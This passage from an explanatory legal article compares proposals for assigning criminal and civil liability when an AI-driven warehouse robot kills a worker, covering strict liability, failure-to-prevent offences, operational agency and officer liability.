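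Slabe's wording also would not cover a company that only buys an AI system, because the defendant must have developed it. In Britain, his proposed offence would change little after a workplace death, because the Health and Safety at Work Act already puts a similar burden of proof on the company. The offence would matter more in the United States, or for harm such as a cyberattack.

### Liability without fault

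The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would rely on civil law instead. As Slabe describes it, Weil's proposal would treat developing the most advanced AI like keeping wild animals. The developer would pay for the harm its system caused, however careful it had been. Claimants would not have to prove that the harm was foreseeable, as they must in negligence, so a developer would gain nothing by staying ignorant of its system's faults.

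Slabe has some sympathy for this but objects that damages only move money and do not condemn anyone. A criminal court can also order a company to withdraw a model or run a compliance programme under supervision. In the warehouse case, Weil's rule may not apply at all, because a robot's person detector may not be advanced enough.

Krook proposes strict criminal liability for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. This would cover companies that no other criminal proposal does. Slabe replies that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. He also thinks a conviction would lose much of its meaning if a company that did everything right could be convicted.

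### The system's design as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang's idea of "operational agency" would keep the existing offences but change how lawyers prove them. A court would examine the goals the system pursued as a proxy for human intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then use a diagram of how the developers, deployers, users and AI systems affected one another to help divide responsibility among the people and companies.

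In the warehouse case, the court might ask whether the software rewarded speed over stopping, what it predicted when it met a crouching figure, and whether it slowed down when unsure. Courts could start doing this without new legislation, and the method traces the robot's behavior back to people's decisions. But the answers are only a proxy for what those people foresaw. If the robot calculated a 30 percent chance that the object ahead was a person, this doesn't prove that the engineer knew it would drive on anyway. Mukherjee and Chang's five case studies concern tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, so they give little idea of how well the method would work in a homicide trial.

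### Convicting the person in charge

Lawmakers could also punish senior officers without proof that they knew what was happening. Slabe cites two Supreme Court cases that allow this for breaches of food and drug law. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a drug company had shipped mislabelled and substandard products. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the defendant was the president of a supermarket chain that had rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Under these cases, an officer who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation can be convicted without having taken part in it, unless he was powerless to prevent or correct it.

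A similar offence for unsafe robots would give directors a strong reason to ask about miss rates and staffing. It would also let courts punish someone who honestly believed that others had dealt with the problem. That may be tolerable when the penalty is small, as with Park's $250 fine, but it would be much harder to justify for homicide.

Military law has a related rule, superior responsibility, under which commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Like respondeat superior, this rule is difficult to apply to an autonomous weapon, which is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Some scholars have therefore proposed a separate offence of negligently deploying an autonomous weapon, based on the commander's own decision to use it. The main objection is that war crimes generally require intent or knowledge,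 so the new offence would either lower that standard or have to be a lesser crime.

### The warehouse under each proposal

Suppose a developer sold the robots to the warehouse company and still updates their software. As before, the engineer, the manager and the monitor each know only one of the three facts. Suppose also that a legislature or court has adopted each proposal in the table.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | What must be proved | Who bears the burden |
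|---|---|---|---|
| Employed algorithms (Diamantis) | The warehouse company, and perhaps the developer, if it controls the robots and benefits from them | Conduct that would show a guilty mind if employees had done it | Prosecution |
| Systems intentionality (Bant) | The warehouse company for staffing and alarms; the developer for its testing | That the system, as actually run, expressed recklessness | Prosecution, but the company must prove a mistake |
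| Corporate culture | Either company | A culture that tolerated the breach, and a human act by the company | Prosecution |
| Negligence viewed as a whole | Either company | That its employees' combined conduct was criminally negligent | Prosecution |
| Failure to prevent harm (Slabe) | The developer only | That its robot caused the death | Prosecution; the developer must prove reasonable precautions |
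| Strict civil liability (Weil) | The developer, if the rule covers such robots | That the robot caused the death | The family |
| Strict criminal liability (Krook) | The developer | That the robot caused a harm the offence covers | Prosecution |
| Operational agency (Mukherjee and Chang) | Whoever the evidence implicates | Ordinary fault, using the robot's design and behaviour as evidence | Prosecution or the family |
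| Officer liability (*Dotterweich* and *Park*) | A senior officer of either company | A breach of the safety law that the officer had authority to prevent | Prosecution, once the officer has produced any evidence of being powerless |

The results change if everyone was careful. Suppose the developer had tested the detector thoroughly, three alert monitors had working alarms, and the robot still failed for reasons nobody could reconstruct. The developer could probably prove the defence in Slabe's proposal, and there would be no pattern of harm or bad practice to support liability under Diamantis's or Bant's. Only strict liability would clearly make the developer liable. It would have to pay the family under Weil's rule and would face conviction under Krook's.

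### Do prosecutors need a new theory?

Sceptics can point out that an AI system rarely kills without some earlier human decision. In the Uber case, Arizona law already allowed a case based on the executives' own negligence, although Mukherjee and Chang describe prosecutors as charging the nearest human because the law could not hold the company responsible. Prosecutors did not need a theory about the software's mind to investigate the executives' negligence, and they need one even less where an offence already concerns the organisation's failings, as under the UK's 2007 Act.

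This objection is weaker in places such as Massachusetts, where a company counts as reckless only if one of its employees was reckless. It also leaves unforeseeable behaviour unpunished, which Sachoulidou would accept.

Other sceptics doubt that punishing companies achieves much. Slabe argues that a conviction puts shareholders' money and officers' careers at risk. But the effect may be slight. If a company has 100 million shares, a $10 million fine costs its owners 10 cents a share, and the manager who cut the number of monitors may own no shares and have left for another job. Prosecuting that manager would be better if there were enough evidence of guilt. In the warehouse case there isn't, so the only alternative to punishing the company is punishing nobody. A court that convicts the company can at least order it to hire more monitors and repair the alarms.
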